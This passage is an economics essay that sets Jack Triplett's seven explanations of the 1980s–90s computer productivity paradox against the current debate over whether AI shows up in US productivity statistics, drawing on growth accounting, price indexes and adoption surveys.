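# Jack Triplett's seven explanations of the computer productivity paradox, and what they say about AI

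## What was the computer productivity paradox, and has it returned with AI?

The computer productivity paradox, or Solow paradox, is the combination of heavy investment in computers and slow growth in measured productivity. It is named after the economist Robert Solow, who wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Over the following decade, economists argued about whether the paradox was real and what might explain it. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, Jack Triplett (1998) grouped the most common explanations into seven and assessed each. Economists now ask the same questions about artificial intelligence, and many of the old explanations are being proposed again.

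### The slowdown behind the remark

Solow's line stung because productivity growth had fallen sharply. According to Triplett's draft, US output per hour of work grew 2.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.1 percent a year after that. Output per hour doubles in about 24 years at the first rate and about 63 at the second. Productivity growth slowed in most other industrialized countries too, and a quarter of a century later Triplett still called the slowdown "a puzzle that has so far resisted all attempts at solution".

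Meanwhile, firms were buying a lot of information technology. Information-processing equipment, which includes telephone equipment, instruments and photocopiers as well as computers, rose from 22 percent of business spending on equipment in 1977 to 34 percent in 1997, while industrial machinery fell from 26 percent to 22 percent. Many economists believed that new technology reaches the workplace mainly through new machines. If they were right, this spending should have ended the slowdown.

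Labor productivity is output per hour worked. The other measure in the dispute is multifactor productivity, which US government statisticians now call total factor productivity. It is output per unit of all inputs combined, including capital as well as labor. If an insurer gives its clerks better computers and they process more claims an hour, labor productivity rises, but multifactor productivity rises only if output grows by more than the additional capital accounts for. Economists use this unexplained growth as a rough gauge of technical progress, though it also reflects economies of scale, shifts of resources between firms and errors in the data.

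Multifactor productivity grew 1.9 percent a year before 1973 and 0.2 percent a year afterwards. That drop of 1.7 percentage points nearly matches the 1.8-point drop in labor productivity growth, so a shortage of new equipment can explain very little of the slowdown.

Triplett thinks Solow "must have been talking about multifactor productivity". He says this in a footnote and offers little support beyond noting that others, such as the economic historian Paul David, had read Solow the same way. But the reading fits. More computers per worker should raise output per hour even if computers are ordinary machines, so labor productivity is a poor test of whether they have changed anything fundamental. Solow did have a fundamental change in mind, since his preceding sentence was about "what everyone feels to have been a technological revolution".

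If statisticians adjust properly for quality, a faster computer counts as more capital, so better computers do not by themselves raise multifactor productivity. Flat multifactor productivity during a computer boom is therefore not surprising. But Triplett points out that labor productivity had also slowed, and more computers should have helped raise it.

### Triplett's seven explanations

Triplett wrote the draft while he was chief economist of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles US gross domestic product. By the time it circulated in May 1998, he had moved to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The paper grew out of remarks he made in Ottawa in April 1997 at a conference on service-sector productivity, and the *Canadian Journal of Economics* published it in 1999. His seven explanations, with his verdict on each, follow.

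1. Computers are not everywhere in any sense that matters economically, because they make up a small share of the capital stock. Triplett accepts this as an account of output growth; on whether it also disposes of the productivity question he says only "Perhaps".
2. Computers only appear to be everywhere, because government price indexes for them fall too fast and so exaggerate how much computing firms buy. He rejects this.
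3. The heaviest users of computers are industries such as finance and insurance, where statisticians measure output badly. He thinks the error probably runs in the right direction and guesses that it is too small.
4. Some of what computers do, such as adding convenience or making work more pleasant, never enters the statistics. He agrees that much of it would go uncounted, but suspects that its admirers oversell it.
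5. The gains will come later, as they did with electricity. He rejects the comparison, because computing power became cheap so much faster than electric power did.
6. Computers are less productive than people think, given all the abandoned projects, forced upgrades and hours lost to relearning software. He leaves this open, and remarks that research does not "go much beyond the insights of Dilbert", the office comic strip.
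7. There is no paradox, because economists have been impressed by the number of new products when what counts is the rate at which they appear. He largely agrees, while conceding that nobody has done the historical work to show what happened to the rate.

These judgments vary widely in quality. Triplett's rejection of explanation 2 rests on worked algebra and on price studies from several industries. It also defends his own agency's price indexes, though that does not make it wrong. He calls his verdict on explanation 3 a guess. The seven explanations do not exclude one another. For example, computers could be a small part of the capital stock and also be used in industries whose output nobody measures well.

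Zvi Griliches, a leading economist of productivity who spoke at the same Ottawa conference, thought it was a mistake to link computers with the slowdown. The slowdown, he said, was "a problem, but not a computer problem". He wanted to know whether it was real and permanent, and he would have looked for its cause in what was happening to science and inventiveness. Triplett quotes this as a strong dissent but proceeds to his list anyway. The objection deserves more weight, because a technology can fail to end a slump that it did not cause. If Griliches was right, economists had to explain the missing contribution of computers and, separately, the weakness of everything else, and most of the seven explanations bear only on the computers.

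### The AI version

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has updated the remark to "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data," as quoted in Rogelberg's *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (2026). Rogelberg also reports a survey of 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in February 2026. Nearly 90 percent of the firms said that AI had made no difference to their employment or productivity over the previous three years. About two-thirds of the executives used AI, but only for about an hour and a half a week. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms that discuss productivity on earnings calls increasingly bring up AI, even though its effects are not clear in aggregate data.

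The picture so far resembles 1987, but the official productivity figures are stronger. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US nonfarm business was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. Multifactor productivity has also picked up, according to the Bureau's annual *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The table shows that release's figures beside the older ones from Triplett's draft, but comparisons are rough because the two sources use data of different vintages.

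| Period | Labor productivity, % a year | Multifactor productivity, % a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | 2.9 | 1.9 | Triplett |
| After 1973 | 1.1 | 0.2 | Triplett |
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.9 | BLS |
| 2000–07 | 2.7 | 1.3 | BLS |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.6 | BLS |
| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 1.0 | BLS |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 | BLS |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.8 | BLS |

The main difference from Solow's day is that productivity growth has risen, and economists are arguing about why. In 1987 it had fallen, and they were looking for a gain that had not arrived. The recent rise is modest. Growth of 2.2 percent a year is exactly the average since 1947, so American productivity growth has returned to normal after a weak period.

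Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity still looks small. Their Federal Reserve Board staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, mostly reflects evidence up to June 2026. They think the recent pickup in productivity mostly predates generative AI, the kind that produces text, code and images on request. They find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but they expect it to have large and lasting effects in time.

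ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so it cannot have started an acceleration that was already under way, though it could have kept one going. The annual figures offer little evidence that it did. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, multifactor productivity growth slowed from 1.6 percent in 2023 to 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025, even as more people used the technology each year. Three annual figures are too few to settle the question, however. The same series rose 3.9 percent in 2021 and fell 1.1 percent in 2022, so the pandemic was still affecting it shortly before. The figures also predate a September 2026 revision of the national accounts that raised labor productivity growth by 0.2 points in both 2024 and 2025.

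Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, thinks the gains from AI began to show in 2025. In a *Financial Times* article that Rogelberg summarizes, he estimated that US productivity grew 2.7 percent that year and attributed the growth to a shift from investing in AI to reaping the benefits. He noted that output was growing briskly while revised figures showed that employers had added very few jobs. The official figure for 2025 productivity growth is now 2.3 percent, well below his estimate and lower than the 3.2 percent of 2024. A more basic problem with his argument is that strong output with little hiring could mean either that AI was replacing hours of work or that firms had been overstaffed.

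In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (July 2026), Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes the recent rise in US productivity growth to earlier overstaffing. He argues that firms kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to rebound, and have been reducing the surplus since. Labor input has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–19, while output growth has barely changed. Luck acknowledges that labor-saving technology would produce the same pattern, so he compared industries using six measures of exposure to AI, one of them built from about two million conversations with the chatbot Claude. None predicted which industries cut hours after 2022 or where productivity accelerated. An industry's earlier overstaffing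 did predict the cut in hours, even after he controlled for each AI measure in turn.

This is the best evidence in the dispute, but the industry data stop in 2024, and Brynjolfsson's claim is about 2025. Luck can rule out an AI effect large enough to move whole industries by 2024, which also rules out AI as the origin of the pickup, but he cannot rule out an effect that came later.

Some of his other evidence is weaker than it looks. He cites a measure of multifactor productivity from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. It grew just 0.07 percent over the year to early 2026, while labor productivity grew roughly 2.5 percent, and CSIS presents the comparison as showing that the boom disappears on closer inspection. But most of the 2.5 percent was not multifactor productivity growth to begin with. In the BLS accounts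 for 2025, labor productivity grew 2.2 percent, of which 0.9 points came from more capital per hour, 0.4 from a more skilled workforce and only 0.8 from multifactor productivity, with a little rounding. The 0.8 is the fair figure to compare with the San Francisco measure. Luck also writes that hours worked are falling, but the BLS figures from November show them rising slightly, by 0.4 percent in 2025 and 0.2 percent over the latest year.

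Other Federal Reserve evidence is mixed. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports Fed research that attributes much of the improvement to increased investment and heavier use of equipment and labor. This supports Luck's doubts about AI's role, but not his finding that capital growth has slowed. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that since generative AI arrived, output per hour in that sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the rest of the economy. One would expect AI's effects to appear there first, but it is only one sector, and its fast growth after 2022 does not show that AI caused it.

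In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes the official forecasts for the US Congress, included a gain from AI in its productivity assumptions for the first time. Luck estimates that federal borrowing over ten years could be about $2.2 trillion higher than planned if the recent acceleration in productivity growth proves temporary.

### The best-known list for AI

The standard list of explanations for the AI productivity paradox predates this dispute. It comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019), which Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson wrote for a conference in September 2017, when the excitement was about image recognition and machine translation. They faced the same puzzle as Solow. US labor productivity growth had fallen from 2.8 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3 percent in 2005–2016, and growth had also slowed in 28 of the 29 other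 countries they examined. The Congressional Budget Office had just cut its productivity forecast.

In "Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox" (2017), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer four possible explanations for why productivity growth has been slow despite advances in AI. The hopes for the technology may be false. The gains may be real but mismeasured. A few firms may be capturing the gains while others waste resources fighting over them, which they call rent dissipation. Or the gains may lag because firms need years to put a new technology to use and reorganize around it. They favor lags, an idea that later grew into the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first dips and then rises.

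Brynjolfsson and his co-authors prefer lags, Triplett's explanation 5, which Triplett rejected. The two papers are much closer on mismeasurement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that it explains the slowdown, since official figures surely left out many benefits of new technology in earlier eras too. Triplett had likewise objected that measurement error would need to have grown after 1973. But their single heading combines his explanations 3 and 4, which obscures a difference between them. Statisticians could in principle measure a bank's output better, but no improvement in method would add a pleasanter working day to gross domestic product, which excludes such things by definition.

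False hopes correspond loosely to explanation 6. Triplett complains there mostly about waste by managers who buy badly and software firms that force upgrades on people, whereas false hopes come from expecting too much of the technology itself. Explanation 6 also contains an early version of rent dissipation. Its closing paragraph discusses computers in the stock market, where better information determines who gets the gains without adding to them. Twenty years later, rent dissipation is a separate category, and automated trading is again one of the examples, along with targeted advertising.

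The lists have similar categories, but this does not show that the later list came from Triplett. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in a footnote that their explanations partly parallel those for the Solow paradox, and they credit a 1993 article by Brynjolfsson, which came five years before Triplett's draft. Triplett never claimed to have invented his categories, since he was reviewing explanations already in common use.

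Three of Triplett's seven explanations are missing from the four that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors consider. Omitting explanation 2, the complaint about computer prices, matters little if Triplett's rebuttal holds. Explanation 7 appears only as background, where they cite findings that research is becoming less productive and that growth shows no sign of accelerating. That is close to the evidence on rates that Triplett had found lacking, but they treat it as a reason for pessimism about the future, not as an answer to the paradox. The absence of explanation 1 is harder to understand, because the simplest reason for not seeing AI in the productivity statistics of 2017 was that there was hardly any of it. By their own figures, worldwide investment in private AI companies was little more than $5 billion in 2016, a tiny amount relative to the world economy.

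## Are computers, or AI, too small a part of the economy to show up?

Computers could be everywhere, as Solow observed, without much output depending on them. Explanation 1 is that computers made up too little of firms' costs to make much difference. Explanation 2 is that firms had even less computing than the official figures suggested, because government price indexes exaggerated how fast computers were getting cheaper.

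### How much a small input can add

Growth accounting splits output growth into a contribution from each input and a remainder. In the version Triplett uses:

> Output growth = (computers' share of total cost × growth in computers) + (other capital's share × its growth) + (labor's share × its growth) + multifactor productivity growth

The weights rest on the assumption that firms keep buying computers until another dollar spent on them earns no more than a dollar spent on anything else. Under that assumption, an input that makes up 1 percent of costs raises output by 0.01 percent when its quantity grows by 1 percent.

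Triplett takes his numbers mainly from a 1994 paper by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. They put computing equipment's share of income at 0.9 percent in 1993, and its contribution to US output growth at 0.21 percentage points a year from 1980 to 1992. These figures imply that the quantity of computing equipment grew about 23 percent a year, since 0.9 percent of 23 is roughly 0.21. Despite this rapid growth, computing equipment accounted for less than a tenth of output growth, which averaged 2.27 percent a year. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh (1995), who also counted land and consumer durables as capital, found a smaller contribution from computers, between 0.12 and 0.15 points in figures they later updated to 1996.

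Computers made up about 14 percent of business purchases of equipment in 1997, but only 2 percent of the capital stock in 1993, by Oliner and Sichel's count. The stock never got very large because firms replaced computers so often.

Oliner and Sichel tried several ways of making the contribution bigger. Counting all information-processing equipment raised it to 0.35 points, and counting hardware, software and the staff who work with them raised it to 0.40. Triplett says the result is unchanged, which is true only in that both numbers are small. Several economists, including Erik Brynjolfsson, had argued that computers earn higher returns than other investments. When Oliner and Sichel assumed higher returns, computing equipment added 0.3 or 0.4 points. Labor productivity growth had fallen by 1.8 points after 1973, so even the generous estimates were far too small to reverse the slowdown.

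But 0.2 points is still a noticeable part of labor productivity growth. Subtracting the growth of hours worked from both sides of the equation gives an account of labor productivity, in which each type of capital contributes its share times its growth per hour. Computers grew so much faster than hours that their contribution barely changes. Labor productivity was growing only 1.1 percent a year, so computers were supplying about a sixth of that growth. They were raising measured productivity all along, but by too little to make up for whatever else had gone wrong.

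Triplett's own caveat is a stronger objection to explanation 1. Computers and multifactor productivity are separate terms in the equation, so a small share for computers cannot explain why multifactor productivity grew slowly. As he puts it, growth accounting explains why growth is not higher, whereas the paradox is about why productivity is not higher. Jorgenson and Stiroh would reply that there is no mystery, because firms were replacing workers and other machines with cheap computers. This fits Stiroh's 1998 study of industries, in which heavier computer use went with higher labor productivity but not with higher multifactor productivity.

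The cost share is a weak argument to anyone who believes that computers did more than this, by letting firms reorganize or invent things nobody paid them for, because a cheap input can have large side effects. Triplett's "Perhaps" on this point seems right.

### Did official indexes exaggerate the fall in computer prices?

Statisticians estimate the quantity of computers firms buy by dividing what firms spend on them by a price index, so if spending stays the same while the index halves, the recorded quantity doubles. The 23 percent growth rate therefore depends heavily on the index. In Triplett's figures, the US index for personal computers fell from 578.7 in 1982 to 25.2 in 1997, a drop of 96 percent.

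Most of that drop reflects improvements in the machines rather than lower sticker prices. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has used hedonic price indexes for computers since 1985. Statisticians build these indexes by comparing many models on sale at the same time and estimating how much buyers pay for additional speed or memory. They use those estimates to calculate what a computer with this year's specifications would have cost last year, then compare that figure with this year's price.

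Edward Denison, a pioneer of growth accounting, objected in 1989 that the computer price index was suspect because nothing else had ever fallen in price so fast. Triplett answers that Denison had not seen comparable indexes because nobody had published them. Researchers later found similar declines for French computers, medical scanners and early automobiles, and even faster ones for semiconductors. Denison also argued that hedonic indexes measure what buyers will pay for quality when they should measure what it costs to produce. Triplett replies that they can measure either, and that no one had shown that the two differ for computers.

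A more popular complaint was that people did not use the power they bought. Someone who had used a quarter of the old computer's capacity now used a tenth of the new one's, and typed letters no faster. Triplett replies that the buyer paid for the capacity, and a price index should record what people buy, whether or not they need it. I would add that idle capacity makes the paradox worse, because it means firms were buying a great deal of computing and getting little for it.

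In 1997, Paul McCarthy objected that the hedonic price indexes for computers must fall too fast. Computers come with software, whose prices fall more slowly than hardware prices, but the indexes adjusted only for hardware. Triplett shows that the indexes actually fall too slowly, as an invented example illustrates.

Suppose a computer cost $1,000 last year and this year's model costs the same. Last year, buyers would have paid $500 more for the new model's better hardware and $100 more for its additional software. A machine as good as the new one would therefore have cost $1,600 last year, so the true price has fallen by 37.5 percent. A statistician who adjusts only for hardware compares the new machine with one costing $1,500 and records a fall of 33 percent, so the price index falls too slowly.

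McCarthy would have been right if statisticians had averaged separate price indexes for speed, memory and software, because leaving out the slowest-falling index makes the average fall faster. But they start from the price of the whole package, so ignoring the additional software amounts to assuming that the buyer got none of it. Triplett does admit that if fast computers tend to come with better software, the estimated value of speed will include some of the software's value, and the resulting error could go either way.

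The complaint appeared again in the *Financial Times* in 2000. *What's New About the New Economy?* (Bosworth and Triplett, 2000) points out that by then a preliminary study had found that personal computer prices were falling as fast in Germany as in the United States. Germany's central bank had also concluded that German investment in information technology would look much larger if measured by American methods.

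Explanation 2 would have done little to resolve the paradox even if it were true. The United States both makes and uses computers, so a slower fall in computer prices would also have meant slower growth in measured output.

### What happened when computers became a bigger share

US productivity growth revived after 1995. Output per hour in nonfarm business grew about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and 2.5 percent a year from 1995 to 1999. Bosworth and Triplett compared new studies by the same two pairs of economists. The table gives Oliner and Sichel's estimates, which count software and communications equipment, as well as computers, as information technology.

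| Contribution to US output growth, points a year | 1973–95 | 1996–99 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology capital | 0.51 | 1.10 | +0.59 |
| Multifactor productivity | 0.36 | 1.16 | +0.80 |
| Labor | 1.35 | 1.81 | +0.46 |
| Other capital | 0.76 | 0.75 | −0.01 |
| Total output growth | 2.99 | 4.82 | +1.83 |

Jorgenson and Stiroh found that the contribution of information technology capital rose from 0.40 to 0.94 points. In both studies, the increase accounts for about a third of the acceleration in output. Faster progress in making computers and chips added roughly another 0.3 points. Together, using and producing information technology explain about two-thirds of the acceleration in labor productivity in both studies.

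This supports explanation 1. Information technology had contributed to growth throughout the slow years, and it contributed more once firms had more of it. Bosworth and Triplett describe its impact as "not so much 'new' as it is larger than before". The estimates themselves are limited evidence, because growth accounting assumes that computers are worth what firms pay for them, and would credit them with a larger contribution even if firms had wasted the money. The better evidence is that labor productivity growth sped up at about the time the arithmetic implied it would.

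The largest part of the acceleration, however, was in multifactor productivity, which explanation 1 does not address. Bosworth and Triplett doubted that computer use had caused this part, though they called the evidence inconclusive. To show the difficulty, they describe a machine-tool factory that had always done final assembly on the third floor. As the machines got bigger, they became harder to get down, until someone suggested assembling them on the ground floor. If an employee suggested this and was paid nothing for it, multifactor productivity rises. If a consultant charged what the idea was worth, the gain counts as the return on a purchased input, and multifactor productivity does not change. Firms pay for computers too, so the gains from using them would be counted in the same way as the consultant's.

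Economists also disagreed about how much of the multifactor gain came from outside the computer and chip industries. Oliner and Sichel estimated it at 0.5 points. Robert Gordon, who attributed half of the acceleration in labor productivity to the business cycle, estimated it at zero.

The revival ended around 2004, although firms kept their computers. The equation is consistent with this, because an input adds to output growth only while the input itself is growing. A firm that already has computers on every desk gets no further growth from them unless it adds more or better ones.

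### How much AI is there?

Survey estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows 24.6 percent by early October. These averages are misleading because most businesses are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI last winter, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculates that 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees had adopted AI by October.

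Other surveys find much higher rates of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the four-country survey of executives behind Rogelberg's article, found that 69 percent of firms used AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for it in September, but the data appear to come from customers of Ramp, a corporate-card company, who are probably not typical. The Census series is also hard to compare over time. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, and now it asks about any business function. Since October 19 it has called the technology "Super Intelligence", on the president's orders.

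For explanation 1, the weight in the equation depends on how much firms spend on AI, but these percentages measure how many firms use it. A business counts as a user if it used AI for anything in the previous two weeks, which could mean one employee asking a chatbot to tidy up an email.

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI software and services brought in about $72 billion worldwide in 2025. That was less than 0.1 percent of world output, which is above $100 trillion. Sales have grown quickly since then, but even five times as much would be under 0.4 percent. By this measure, AI was a much smaller part of the economy in 2025 than computers were when Solow wrote.

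A small share is a weaker explanation for AI than it was for computers, though, because AI is growing much faster. Suppose AI services make up 0.2 percent of costs and firms double their use of them in a year. The equation uses continuous growth rates, in which doubling counts as 69 percent, so AI would add about 0.14 percentage points to growth. That is two-thirds of what computers added in the 1980s, but it would be very hard to detect in productivity figures that can move by more than half a point from one year to the next.

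### Building data centers and using AI

Most spending on AI so far has gone into building it. Bontadini and colleagues estimate worldwide sales of AI chips at $180 billion in 2025, two and a half times what customers paid for AI software and services.

Building a data center raises GDP even if nobody ever finds a good use for it, because investment is part of GDP (though imported chips are subtracted from the total). Construction need not raise productivity, because the builders and equipment makers work more hours as well as produce more. Once the center opens, its buildings and chips become part of the capital stock and can raise labor productivity. People expect a different gain from AI, in the businesses that use it, such as an insurer whose clerks settle more claims in a day.

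Carollo and colleagues find that the data center boom has pushed up prices for memory chips and other inputs, and that these increases, along with higher software prices, have raised headline inflation. Some of the extra spending therefore reflects higher prices rather than more equipment.

The income AI earns in other industries would show whether it has spread beyond the companies that make it. The national accounts do not list AI separately, so Bontadini and colleagues track digital capital as a whole. Its share of US income has risen, with software's share climbing sharply since 2017, but the increase is mostly in the industries that produce software and is modest elsewhere.

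Accounting explains part of this. If an insurer buys servers and software, they count as its capital. If it rents an AI model over the internet, the payment counts as a running expense, like electricity, and the income is recorded at the AI company. When Bontadini and colleagues add cloud payments back to the industries that make them, the gap between software producers and everyone else narrows. They could not separate AI from ordinary cloud computing, so it is unclear how much of the narrowing is due to AI. This adjustment would also leave the national total roughly unchanged, because it moves income from one industry to another.

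### Explanation 2 in reverse

People complained that official statistics showed computer prices falling too fast. For AI, the statistics are more likely to show prices falling too slowly. Hedonic methods, which adjust prices for quality, need a stable list of measurable features, such as speed and memory, and AI models improve in ways that do not fit such a list.

Bontadini and colleagues built an experimental price index from 21 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. The trend price of a token from a leading model fell 24.5 percent a year. Adjusted for the models' capabilities, it fell 38.5 percent a year, and no official index records this improvement.

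I would trust the direction of that gap more than its size — any sensible adjustment for better models makes the price fall faster.

The size of the adjusted price decline depends on dividing each price by a benchmark score whose scale is arbitrary. GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 130, but this does not mean GPT-5 is 15 percent more useful. The sample is also small, and the 95 percent range for the adjusted decline runs from 14 to 56 percent a year.

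McCarthy's bundling problem applies to AI too. Microsoft's personal Office subscription cost $70 a year from 2017, and since January 2025 a version with AI features has cost $100. A price collector who ignores the new features will record a 43 percent price increase and no improvement in the product.

Better price indexes would raise AI's measured output but add little to GDP. When a firm buys AI as a running expense, a price index that falls faster raises the AI company's measured output and the customer's measured purchases by the same amount, so GDP doesn't change. For example, the Bureau of Economic Analysis introduced a quality-adjusted price index for cloud services in 2023, which changed the recorded output of individual industries but not GDP. Better indexes would raise GDP only through AI that households buy or that counts as investment or exports.

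### How large could AI's contribution become?

New technologies usually start as a tiny share of the economy. Steam capital earned about 0.1 percent of British income between 1760 and 1800, and steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Between 1830 and 1860 it added 0.29 points a year. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, use this history to argue that AI will matter sooner, because it works through software, which is already a large part of the economy.

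Software capital earned 6.9 percent of US nonfarm business income in 2017–24, and the amount of it per hour worked grew nearly 10 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to annual labor productivity growth of about 0.67 percentage points, three times that of computers in the 1980s. Adding the software industry's own productivity gains brings the total to 1 point, or half of all labor productivity growth in those years. The four economists conclude that AI is already visible in the statistics, but their figures cover all software, most of which is not AI. They later estimated that products without the new AI features still made up 83 percent of the world software market in 2025.

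They estimate that in the long run AI could add as much as 1 percentage point a year to US labor productivity growth and about 0.3 points in Europe. For the United States, they assume that AI raises multifactor productivity growth by 2.5 points a year in the 15 percent of the economy that produces intangible capital, such as software, research, designs and marketing. This directly adds 15 percent of 2.5 points, or about 0.4 points. It also makes intangible capital cheaper, so other firms use more of it, which adds about 0.6 points.

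Both assumptions are generous. The 2.5 points come from the software industry, whose lead over the rest of business in multifactor productivity growth widened by 2.6 points after 2017. The estimate attributes all of that widening to AI and assumes that AI will do the same for marketing and design. Applied to software alone, the same formula gives a little over 0.4 points. The model also has no timetable, so even if 1 point a year is right, we can't use the model to determine whether any of that gain should have appeared by 2026.

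## Are the gains real but missing from the statistics?

Growth accounting can credit computers only with output that statisticians record. If an insurer's computers help it settle claims faster, but statisticians estimate its output from the size of its staff, the improvement doesn't show up in the statistics. *Productivity in the U.S. Services Sector* (Triplett and Bosworth, 2004) reports that US statisticians estimated the output of major service industries in roughly this way for many years. Explanation 3 is that statisticians measured output worst in the industries that bought the most computers. Explanation 4 is that computers also brought benefits that economic statistics aren't designed to count.

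### Computers in badly measured industries

In 1994 Griliches pointed out that more than 70 percent of private US computer investment was in trade, finance, insurance, real estate and other services. Output is hard to measure in all of these industries and hard even to define in some. He concluded that the effects of computers on productivity were probably real but "largely invisible in the data".

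Triplett agrees that the badly measured part of the economy is large enough to matter. He estimates that services, excluding housing, make up about 43 percent of final private demand. He counts only final sales because errors in measuring sales between businesses cancel out of total output. The same is true of errors in measuring the AI services that firms buy.

Measurement error can explain the paradox only if the official statistics also understate growth. Economists who tried better measures of bank output did not find faster growth. In one study, multifactor productivity in banking fell during a period when the official figure for labor productivity rose sharply. This comparison is weaker evidence than Triplett suggests, because it mixes two kinds of productivity. A bank that replaces tellers with expensive machines can raise its output per hour of labor while producing less from its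 combined inputs.

Cash machines are a better example of the difficulty. A machine handles a transaction for about half what a teller costs, but customers withdraw smaller amounts and make about twice as many transactions, so the bank saves almost nothing. The remaining benefit is convenience, which banks typically did not charge for, so someone would have to estimate its value to customers. Triplett is unsure how much this would add. He mentions a large bank that quickly lost many customers after pushing them away from human tellers, but that only shows that people wanted tellers as well.

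Stiroh studied 35 industries and found that, in those that used computers most, multifactor productivity growth fell as computer use rose. This fits Griliches's argument, since uncounted output would explain it. But Stiroh found the same pattern in manufacturing industries such as stone, clay and glass, where few people had complained about how statisticians measure output.

The strongest objection is that statisticians also measured services badly before 1973, and a constant error cannot make measured growth fall. For mismeasurement to explain the slowdown, either the error must have grown or the badly measured industries must have become a bigger part of the economy. Triplett found little evidence that the error had grown. Services had expanded, but by too little to account for the slowdown. Both changes would also have been gradual, whereas productivity growth dropped suddenly.

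The Boskin Commission, a panel of economists that reported to Congress in 1996, estimated that the consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. Services accounted for about 0.4 points of this. Statisticians use these prices to calculate household consumption, so most of the 0.4 points would also be missing from measured output growth. Even if the whole services error had begun in 1973, it would explain less than a quarter of the 1.8-point fall in labor productivity growth.

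Triplett concludes that mismeasurement probably has "the right sign" but guesses that it is too weak to explain the paradox. His argument about timing, however, applies only to the slowdown. A constant error could still have hidden part of computers' contribution, and he concedes that it may have.

### Pleasanter work and a toy company

Triplett's first example of explanation 4 is office software. Windows replaced typed commands with pictures and menus, which needed much more computing power. If the pictures help people get more done, the gain shows up in output per hour. If they only make work more fun, employees are enjoying what Triplett calls "consumption on the job", which no economic statistic includes. He suspects the technologists oversold these improvements, but he has no measurement of their value.

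He also describes a toy company that once manufactured in the United States. Now its American head office designs the toys and plans the marketing, while contractors in Asia make the toys and ship them directly to American stores. An office somewhere like the Bahamas handles the billing. Computers and cheap telecommunications made this very profitable arrangement possible. But some of the productivity gains may belong to foreign factories, shipping lines and banks. Only the head office remains in the United States, and its output has no natural unit. Statisticians used to add a head office's costs to those of the industry it managed. A new classification in the late 1990s made head offices a separate industry, but it did not settle how to define their output.

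The toy company belongs under explanation 3, because design and marketing are paid work that better statistics could capture. Globalization can also cause US figures to overstate growth. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) estimates that official figures understated import growth and therefore overstated US output growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2004.

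### Services after 1995

When Triplett studied services again with Barry Bosworth, they found that the pattern had reversed. Multifactor productivity in service industries grew 1.5 percent a year from 1995 to 2001, up from 0.3 percent before, while its growth rate in goods-producing industries hardly rose. Services accounted for 73 percent of the country's labor productivity growth in those years. Labor productivity rose in 24 of the 29 service industries they studied.

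Triplett and Bosworth's *Productivity Measurement Issues in Services Industries* (2003) adds that information technology was already contributing prominently to services before 1995. Growth accounting would show such a contribution even if output were badly measured, so the acceleration in measured output is a better answer to Griliches. It shows that the statistics could register a large improvement in services.

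Part of the improvement, however, came from changes in how the statistics were measured. Triplett and Bosworth leave open how much, except in medical care, where they are sure that new price indexes caused the acceleration. These indexes rose more slowly than the ones they replaced, and labor productivity growth in medical care rose from −0.5 percent a year to 0.7 percent. For mental health care, Triplett calculated that better price indexes would change output growth in 1990–95 from −1.4 percent a year to 5 percent. An error of more than 6 percentage points a year is far larger than anything in his 1998 argument, though it has no obvious connection with computers.

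The work on services changed Triplett's view of the data more than his view of the paradox. The 2004 book calls the belief that services statistics are too poor to use "outdated", but notes that measured productivity in some industries fell for years, which suggests that serious errors remained. A footnote in the 2003 article still expresses doubt that anyone measured services better in the 1950s and 1960s. That doubt was his main objection to explanation 3. He also did not claim to have solved the original puzzle. Bosworth and Triplett (2003), in *Services Productivity in the United States*, write that it "was never resolved, just abandoned" once productivity growth picked up.

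### The argument returns after 2004

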